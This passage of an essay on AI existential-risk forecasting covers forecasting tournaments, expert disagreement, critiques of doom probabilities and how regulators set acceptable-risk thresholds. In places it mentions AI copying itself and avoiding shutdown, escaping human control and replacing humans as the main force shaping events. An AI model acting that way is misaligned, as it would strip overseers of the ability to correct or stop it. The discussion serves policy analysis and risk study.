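The way people disagree also helps to classify the danger. If estimates converge as evidence arrives, the problem was a lack of evidence, which is strict uncertainty. If people share the evidence, understand each other's arguments and still disagree because they frame the question differently, the problem is ambiguity. A long disagreement doesn't prove ambiguity, because the evidence needed to settle it may not have arrived. Two geologists can argue for decades about what lies under a mountain if nobody has drilled.

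### A tournament and a long argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For five months, 169 people estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other causes. Some were experts in these dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that a prize for accuracy about the year 2100 would come too late to motivate anyone, so the organisers tried paying bonuses for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

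The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent, an eightfold difference. The AI experts differed more among themselves. A quarter of them put the chance at 0.25 percent or lower and a quarter at 12 percent or higher, a 48-fold spread. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers were paying them to persuade each other.

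The tournament was an imperfect test of whether debate works. Commenters on the announcement noted that about half the experts dropped out, and some participants recalled slow written exchanges with people they hardly knew. The estimates may also depend on how the organisers asked for them. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities.

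The institute tried again in spring 2023 with a smaller group and much more discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but their estimates changed little. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The debate explains little of the worried group's drop, since half of the worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the growing attention to AI from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

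Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

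Arithmetic explains some of this apparent stubbornness. A person's current estimate is already an average of the estimates they might hold after learning more, weighted by how likely they think each is. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk at 25 percent, a sceptic puts it at 1 percent, and both give some event a 20 percent chance. Their estimates will move to 45 and 3 percent if the event happens, and to 20 and 0.5 percent if it doesn't. The gap will be 42 points or 19.5, but its average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is still 24. As long as the worried forecaster remains the more worried of the two, they can expect a question to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely its possible answers are. In the 2022 tournament, the experts and superforecasters had often agreed about AI in the short term.

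The two sides in the 2023 project agreed more about the distant future than the headline figures suggest. Both thought AI would almost certainly outperform people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40 percent chance, and the sceptics 30 percent, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping events by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

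When AI will overtake people and whether it will develop dangerous goals are questions of fact. A complete record of the next century would settle them, so by the test above this part of the dispute is strict uncertainty. But Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences in outlook that eight weeks of argument barely changed. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust an argument with many theoretical steps. Choosing different past events to learn from is a difference in framing, though an unusual one, because later events could still show that one group chose badly.

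### What has happened since

By late 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI reached that score in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and experts 24.6 percent.

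The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, despite this apparent advantage for the people who worry more. Their overall accuracy was similar partly because the experts had been even more over-optimistic than the superforecasters about clean hydrogen and removing carbon dioxide from the air. Participants who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction than those who did badly. The results therefore gave no good reason to prefer either side's estimate for 2100.

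The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between people, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. If the experts were all confident and differed only in their frames, nearly all the variation would be between people. The figure covers every question in the survey, most of which are not about catastrophe, but it suggests that many experts are aware of how limited their knowledge is.

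The Forecasting Research Institute can also ask its standing panel the same question again later. It first did so with a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Repeating questions about catastrophe would show whether the panel's estimates move closer together as evidence arrives.

### Whether better-informed experts worry more

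Experts may disagree because some of them have not studied AI safety. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that many highly skilled researchers had little exposure to the field's main ideas. Those who knew least about these ideas were also the least concerned. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises Field's respondents as two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they cannot.

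If ignorance of the arguments explained the gap, teaching people the arguments should close it. The 2023 project came close to testing this. Sceptics who had spent 80 hours on the material and could restate the case for worry still put the risk at about 1 in 800. Field's correlation could also arise because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Differences in familiarity may well explain some of the disagreement among machine-learning researchers in general, but they can't explain much of it among people who have done the reading.

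Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suspects that some of the disagreement is only about what the number means. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of a six-sided die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. If the number measures how strongly the evidence supports rolling a star, it is 1 in 6, because only one face definitely has one. If it measures how far a star remains possible, it is 4 in 6, because the three hidden faces might all have stars. Extrapolating from the visible faces gives 1 in 3.

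Lohn would therefore ask experts for three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. An expert who answers 0.25, 0.75 and 0 is sure of the odds. One who answers 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 knows next to nothing, but what evidence they have is split in the same one-to-three ratio, so both experts might report a 25 percent chance. A minister ought to treat those two reports very differently. Nobody has yet shown how much this method would narrow the gap between sceptics and worriers, but it would at least reveal whether they disagree about the evidence or about how to turn ignorance into a percentage.

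### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that there are only three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it, and that none works for extinction from AI.

*Induction* relies on past cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and its estimates might vary by 20 percent depending on which drivers it counts as similar. For AI, people have tried comparisons with extinct animals and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that neither provides evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They admit that no event has perfect precedents, so the difference between AI and car accidents is one of degree, but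 they consider it very large.

*Deduction* relies on a trusted theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. With AI, the unknowns are how technology will develop and how governments will respond, and no comparable theory covers either.

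That leaves *subjective* judgement, in which a forecaster offers a number and asks people to trust it because of past success. Narayanan and Kapoor challenge this with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another does too, but never gives a forecast below 1 percent, so she would rate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousand times too high. If the events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, they calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell from the scores who is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, the Brier score.

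The Brier score shows why. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not, so lower is better. If an event's true chance is 0.1 percent, the second forecaster, who says 1 percent, scores on average only 0.000081 points worse than the first. If both correctly give an ordinary event a 70 percent chance, each scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Luck on an ordinary question therefore affects scores far more than a tenfold error about a rare event, which is the error that matters most for catastrophes.

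Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Both reasons are plausible, but neither shows how large the bias is. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think the people who want to restrict AI bear the burden of proof. Someone who thinks developers should bear it would want to examine those reasons too.

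Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus and before that at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied in defense of forecasting in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She points out that people make claims about the future anyway, and that words such as "negligible" mean different things to different readers. But numbers can also mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent.

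Hickman also thinks changing estimates are useful in themselves. In December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34 percent chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure reached 70 percent about two weeks before the invasion, while some newspapers were still predicting peace. This is good evidence that crowds can forecast wars. But troops were massing on a border, and everyone knew the answer within months, so the example doesn't help much in judging forecasts of an event that would happen once, decades from now, if at all.

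One of her examples may support the use of numbers more than she intended. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1 percent chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. Simple arithmetic is enough to find the mistake, but it would have been hidden if the sceptic had said only "very unlikely, but I'd worry more after an attack".

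Her last argument is that people should trust forecasters who have been right about AI so far. The tournament results count against this, because short-term accuracy had no clear relationship with views on extinction. They also count against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that, if anyone must use these estimates, the superforecasters' deserve more weight than the AI experts'. Over three years of results, superforecasters showed no general advantage, and they did worse on AI.

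Hickman's criticism of their policy advice is stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know which policies raise it. Their better suggestion is that governments choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes a formal version called robust decision making, in which analysts test each policy against hundreds of possible futures and look for the ones in which it fails. This approach works well for a backup power supply but less well for a long pause in AI development, which looks wise in some of those futures and very wasteful in others.

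Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the slow pace at which people and organisations change will hold back its effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test AI regularly on long, open-ended research tasks to get early warning of it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written.

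The essay therefore fits their earlier argument without adding to it. They would still build up society's resilience instead of acting on a probability of doom. But their repeated tests could change people's minds, including their own, because a run of accepted papers would be evidence against the "growing chasm" they see between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. That part of the dispute involves strict uncertainty. Their complaint that some people defend existing institutions as a goal in itself is about what is worth preserving, which no test of a research agent will settle.

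### Harms with a record and harms without one

Most of this argument concerns extinction, the hardest case. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also considered smaller harms. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results, which the table shows beside the 2022 estimate for extinction.

| Harm | Median expert's estimate | Past events to compare it with |
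|---|---|---|
| **AI causes human extinction by 2100** | 3% (in 2022) | None |
| **AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10 percent of people within five years, by 2100** | 2% if AI progresses slowly, 10% if rapidly | None involving AI |
| **AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050** | 62% | Accidents and cyberattacks |
| **Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031** | $46 billion if AI progresses slowly, $70 billion if rapidly | Yearly totals |

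For the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the median superforecaster gave a probability of 70 percent, compared with the experts' 62 percent. Large probabilities have less room to differ by a multiple, so odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, are a fairer comparison. The two groups' odds differ by a factor of about 1.4 here, compared with about 8 in the 2022 estimates of extinction. The public's median was 35 percent, so close agreement was not inevitable. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, which are familiar enough to reason about.

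Experts' estimates of the risk of a global catastrophe depend heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030. The median expert's estimate for 2100 is five times as high if progress is rapid. Some of the disagreement about catastrophe is therefore about AI progress over the next few years, and it should shrink as those years pass. Experts also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a disaster killed a tenth of humanity, and that disagreement will take longer to resolve.

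Not all surveys of nearer harms agree. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk, over three rounds that let them see each other's reasons and revise their answers. If governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. AI with dangerous capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5 percent. The institute's panel gave a global catastrophe by 2030 a 1 percent chance, even if AI progressed rapidly.

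Most of that gap probably comes from the definitions. Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths as a catastrophe, while a tenth of the world's population is about 800 million people. They also counted $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. They warn that their experts may have pictured different routes to the same threshold, and that small changes in the definitions could push a risk above or below 10 percent. They describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies. The margin of error around the 21.5 percent, from 16.9 to 26.4, shows how precisely they measured the panel's average belief, not how close that belief is to the truth.

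Cybercrime comes closest to a calculable risk. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and each new total will show which forecasts were too low. If losses kept doubling every three years, they would reach about $84 billion in 2031, well above the experts' median forecast even for rapid AI progress. The experts may have good reasons to expect slower growth, but a regulator should ask what they are, because individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

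Even here, the record covers all cybercrime and does not separate out the share that AI causes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* adds that the standard methods for quantifying cyber risk assume human attackers whose behaviour is fairly stable, so these methods may work less well once AI systems carry out attacks themselves. The record is less useful for estimating the risk of an attack that shuts down a national power grid than the risk of fraud, and less useful still for a man-made epidemic. There is no record for extinction, and estimates of its risk also have to allow for ways it could happen that nobody has imagined.

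Whether a threshold covers a calculable risk therefore depends on the harm involved. California's law starts at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Experts and superforecasters broadly agree on the risk of harm at that scale, and events could prove them wrong within a decade or so. Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk extends to threats to human existence, and the 2023 groups' estimates of that risk still differed by a factor of more than 150 after eight weeks of argument. A regulator could reasonably set a numerical limit on expected cybercrime losses and adjust it every year, but a limit on the chance of extinction would depend mostly on which forecasters the regulator had asked.

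## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Even if every forecaster correctly agreed that a new AI model had a 1-in-10-million yearly chance of causing an incident that kills 1,000 people, a regulator would still have to decide whether that risk was acceptable. Existing rules for other dangers would lead to opposite decisions. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of official limits for accidents of this size. British authorities accept a yearly chance below 1 in a million for the transport of dangerous substances, while the Swiss environment office rejects anything above 1 in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels. The AI model's risk would be a tenth of the British limit but a hundred times the Swiss limit.

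Some of that difference may come from what each limit covers. A limit for one tunnel ought to be stricter than a limit for a whole country's chemical traffic, because a country has many tunnels. But across industries and countries, the acceptable chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Differences in coverage probably don't explain all of that range. The rest reflects different views about how much danger people should have to accept and what they should get in return.

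### How regulators choose a number

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators mostly choose risk limits by looking at the risks people already take, copying another industry's limits, or weighing costs against benefits.

Regulators most often set a risk limit by copying an existing one, and many have ended up limiting a person's yearly risk of death to 1 in a million. For 10,000 people living near a chemical plant, this allows one expected death a century. If a regulator copied this limit for an AI model that could affect all 8 billion people on Earth, the limit would allow 8,000 expected deaths a year.

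The risks people already take are also hard to use as a guide to acceptable AI risk. Drivers accept some danger, but they benefit from the journey and can choose to stay at home. Someone who dies in an epidemic that an AI model helped to start may never have used the model.

Few regulators have systematically weighed costs against benefits. Shipping regulators calculated how much benefit society gets from aviation for each death it causes, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because a basic scientific discovery may be worth far more to the world than to the company whose model produced it. They still think regulators may have to attempt some weighing of this kind, since no other industry's benefits closely match AI's.

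Anyone who decides how much risk is acceptable has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of safeguards should count, and choose how cautious to be when all these estimates are uncertain.

An invented example shows how the first two work. Everyone agrees that an AI model, released without safeguards, has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of helping someone start an epidemic that kills 200,000 people, so the expected toll is 200 deaths a year. They also agree that the model would save 300 patients a year through earlier diagnosis. A light filter on biology questions would prevent 75 percent of the expected deaths but hinder some doctors. A strict filter would prevent 95 percent but hinder more doctors.

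One assessor counts every life equally, while another counts each death in the epidemic twice because the victims never agreed to the risk and most would have gained nothing from the model.

| | Expected deaths | Patients saved | Net benefit, equal weights | Net benefit, epidemic deaths doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No filter** | 200 | 300 | +100 | −100 |
| **Light filter** | 50 | 240 | +190 | +140 |
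| **Strict filter** | 10 | 170 | +160 | +150 |

If a model must do more good than harm, the first assessor would pass the unfiltered model and the second would fail it. The first prefers the light filter, because the strict one loses 70 patients to prevent 40 deaths. The second counts those 40 deaths as 80, and so prefers the strict filter. Both positions are defensible, and more research on the model would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree about everything it does.

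Totals like these also don't show who the victims are. American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where schools, hospitals and prisons are at risk, although a death there adds no more to the total than a death anywhere else. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by British MPs and peers, raises the same concern about harms AI already causes, such as software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. The committee objects that developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot a danger. It wants whoever is best placed to prevent a harm to be responsible for it.

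How cautious to be about uncertain estimates depends on whether it seems worse to block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. Suppose the limit is 100 expected deaths, and analysts think the figure for the light filter is probably 50 but could be anywhere from 10 to 250. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, the 2025 proposals from the University of California, Berkeley, describes two ways to apply a limit to such a range. An assessor could compare the limit with the average estimate and approve the model, or compare it with the top of the range and reject it. Using the top of the range blocks more harmless models but lets through fewer dangerous ones. If everyone knew the true probabilities, this trade-off would mostly disappear, but the two assessors in the table would still disagree.

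### The choice of baseline

Each row of the table compares the model with a world that lacks it. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer this kind of comparison, which measures marginal risk, for existing dangers such as cyberattacks. They say the increase should be expressed as an amount, not a percentage, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. They are unsure whether the baseline should include AI models that are already available, and if so, whose.

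Whether a model passes can depend on what its developer expects other companies to do. Suppose two companies are each about to release a model that would help attackers. If one releases, 30 more people will die each year, but if both do, the total is only 32, because most attackers need just one such model. The limit is 10 added deaths a year per model. A company that expects its rival to release counts its own contribution as 2 deaths and goes ahead, while one that expects its rival to hold back counts 30 and holds back too. The same two models under the same limit could therefore lead to 32 deaths a year or none. Koessler and colleagues warn that every company may behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will.

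The Berkeley researchers call comparison with existing models a "slippery slope" because each release raises the baseline, and the total risk with it. They are most worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The danger from a rival's closed model isn't permanent, because the company can withdraw it, but an open model can't be withdrawn once it is released. If a developer compared each open model with its own previous one, it would be justifying a new danger by citing an earlier one that it had created and could no longer undo.

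Still, there is a good argument for using marginal risk. A company that refuses to release a model when people can already download an equally capable one gives up the benefits and prevents almost no harm. Marginal risk measures what one company's decision would change, while total risk measures the danger everyone faces. A regulator whose rules bind every company can act on total risk, but a single company mostly can't, so the choice of baseline depends partly on who is making the decision.

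Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses the most general form of the competitor baseline in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He describes how leaders of AI companies justify building a technology that they admit might destroy humanity by saying that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares is not sure whether that reason is good enough, but he thinks a company relying on it must do everything in its power to change the circumstances. In terms of the baseline, this means lowering it as well as staying below it.

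### Who sets the limits now

AI developers mostly decide how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company implicitly makes this decision whenever it releases a model. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to make it. According to Ziosi and colleagues, in established risk management an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before analysing the risk. Even then, a company that sets its own criteria is judging risks that other people bear.

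British MPs from three parties objected to this arrangement in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concludes that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with "Government, accountable to Parliament". It lists ten gaps in how the UK handles AI safety. The first is that nobody has defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The others include the lack of power to demand access to a model or halt its deployment. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but it is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. If the institute judged a model too dangerous and the company disagreed, nothing would guarantee that anyone acted on the institute's view.

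A British definition of acceptable harm would also have limited reach. As the committee acknowledges, companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. Even if Parliament kept a model off the British market, someone elsewhere could use it to start an epidemic that spread to Britain. The committee is therefore also collecting evidence for a global convention on AI safety, which it hopes the UK will help to secure in 2027.

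Elected politicians do not agree among themselves either. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. On 30 November, Burnham proposed his own line, that humans must always retain control over AI systems, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute about companies using AI to build their next models. The institute told him that how far this would go was "highly uncertain", according to the transcript published by the committee's chair in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

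Precautionary rules are attractive because, as with Burnham's principle, people can state them without a better estimate of the risk. But a very capable model might always have some small chance of escaping control, in which case the principle, taken literally, would forbid all such models. If the principle is read more loosely, someone else still has to decide how small the chance must be.

Under the Berkeley proposals, researchers and civil society would assess how severe the wider harms to society are, regulators would state how much harm is acceptable, and developers would have to keep their models below that level. The people setting thresholds would include specialists in fields such as human rights and environmental science. Any threshold would also have to be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict on a model. Few of the companies'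 current thresholds would meet this requirement, because they depend so much on words like "significant". The researchers offer a template but leave others to decide which outcomes are intolerable.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, led a much blunter objection, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It appeared on 18 November, the same day as the British committee's report and the day before Anthropic began selling shares to the public. The signatories say that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also say that it has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests, and they reject what they call its attempt to "amass power in the name of the greater good". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the statement as a challenge to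 the company's safety branding. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

The signatories include Soares, who fears that superintelligence would kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting faster AI development. They are very unlikely to agree on how great the danger is, so their shared complaint must be about something else. Judging by the text, they seem to object to Anthropic's claim to be a trustworthy judge of the risks it takes. The statement is weaker as a guide to what should happen instead, because it proposes neither a limit nor anyone to set one. Some signatories also run or helped found other AI companies. And "quietly" is a harsh description of how Anthropic weakened its pledges, since it announced the February rewrite and explained it at length.

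### Advice that keeps the disagreement visible

People who think the problem is ambiguity do not expect a better-qualified judge to find the right number. Stirling wants experts to give "plural and conditional" advice, which offers more than one answer and states the assumptions behind each.

For the diagnosis model, an adviser could tell a minister the following:

- If an epidemic death counts for less than 1.75 times as much as a patient's life saved, choose the light filter.
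- If it counts for between 1.75 and 17 times as much, choose the strict filter.
- If it counts for more than 17 times as much, do not release the model.

Releasing the model without a filter makes sense only if an epidemic death counts less than 0.4 times as much as a patient's life, and few people would defend that weighting in public. Advice like this leaves the decision to the minister, but it rules out one option, shows what the remaining choice depends on, and makes it harder to pass the decision off as a scientific finding.

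Stirling points to the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, which publishes its members' dissents. Ministers and markets cope well with the disagreement, which answers the common complaint that decision-makers can only use a single recommendation.

The comparison is less helpful in two other respects. The government sets the committee's inflation target, so the members mostly disagree about how to reach it, whereas with AI the goal itself is in dispute. The committee can also reverse a mistake at its next meeting a few weeks later, but a company cannot take back an open-weight model it has released. Published dissents would therefore work best for a panel that advises on whether a model meets a limit that someone with the authority has already set.

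Public deliberation, which the IRGC recommends for ambiguous risks, has a role in setting the acceptable level of risk. One option is to pair two panels. Experts would estimate the deaths and the lives saved in each row of the table, and members of the public, chosen by lot and given time to question the experts, would consider how to weigh them. These tasks are not fully separate, because whoever draws up the table decides which harms get a column. The lay panel would therefore need to see the list of harms early enough to change it.

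Consultation can change such a list, as it did for the Berkeley proposals. The first draft, from November 2024, listed only malicious uses of a model's capabilities as intolerable. In December the researchers held an online workshop with people from universities, companies, civil society and government, and they also took comments by email. In the revised version they added harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption. But the people they consulted were mostly specialists, and nobody knows whether a panel of people chosen by lottery would have made the same additions.

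### The American nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission consulted the public on numerical safety goals for nuclear power stations, which it published in 1983. Koessler and colleagues cite the goals as an example of letting the public take part in setting a threshold. The goals say that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. The same percentage applies to deaths from cancer. About one American in 2,000 died in an accident each year at the time, so the first goal allowed an added risk of roughly 1 in 2 million a year.

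People without technical training can understand a limit set at a tenth of a percent of the danger they already live with, and can say whether it seems too high. The commission also explained that its standard came from comparing nuclear power with coal, which it called "the competing form of generating electricity". The commission has since used the goals mainly to work out which safety measures to require, which is close to how Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds.

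Consultation still left the commissioners with choices to make. They compared reactors with coal, a dirty and dangerous fuel, which was more generous to reactors than comparing them with using less electricity. They measured the risk to individuals within a mile of the plant and to the wider population within 50 miles. A wide circle includes many people who live too far away to be in much danger, which lowers the average risk. Someone who disputed the comparison or the radius could reasonably reject the resulting number.

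The goals are therefore good evidence that public deliberation can produce a numerical limit, but much weaker evidence that it ends disagreement, since Americans kept disagreeing about nuclear power. Consulting the public on an AI limit would also be harder, because the people at risk from a reactor live around it and can go to a meeting, while those at risk from an AI model could be anywhere. Engineers at least had a method for estimating whether a reactor met the goals, even if its margins of error were large.

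### Speed, capture and indecision

The public does not need to deliberate about every new model, which would be impractical because companies release them every few months and a public consultation can easily take longer. How much danger people will tolerate from an epidemic does not change each time a company trains a new system. A government could therefore settle the tolerable level once and review it every few years, while developers and regulators kept updating the capability thresholds and tests that apply it. This is one way to provide what the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asks for, which is regulation flexible enough to keep pace with the technology. Consultation can also be quick. The Berkeley group went from its first roundtable to revised proposals in about three months, though it did not try to reach the general public.

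Capture is a more serious worry. AI companies know more about their models than anyone else, can afford to attend every hearing, and have a great deal of money at stake (Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion). If they dominated a consultation, it might approve the limits they already use and make those limits look democratic. Governments have their own interests too. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the British government's approach to AI had focused on economic growth. Drawing panel members by lot would help, since companies could not choose who took part, and so would publishing the minority's reasons. Neither settles who briefs the panel. But the objection applies at least as strongly to the present system, in which the company that profits from a release also decides whether the risk is acceptable.

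The remaining objection is that people who disagree about values may talk for years and decide nothing, and some evidence supports it. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union announced that they would define thresholds for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in early 2025. The EU's code of practice, published after the Paris summit, still sets no maximum probability. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, October 2026) described a British government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

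Supporters of deliberation can reply that it does not have to end in consensus. The Bank of England's committee votes on a fixed date even if its members disagree, and a panel on AI risk could do the same. A government could also set a provisional limit at the start, strict enough that companies would want the discussion to finish. Without one, developers would keep setting the limits during the debate, so those who prefer that arrangement would benefit from a long one.
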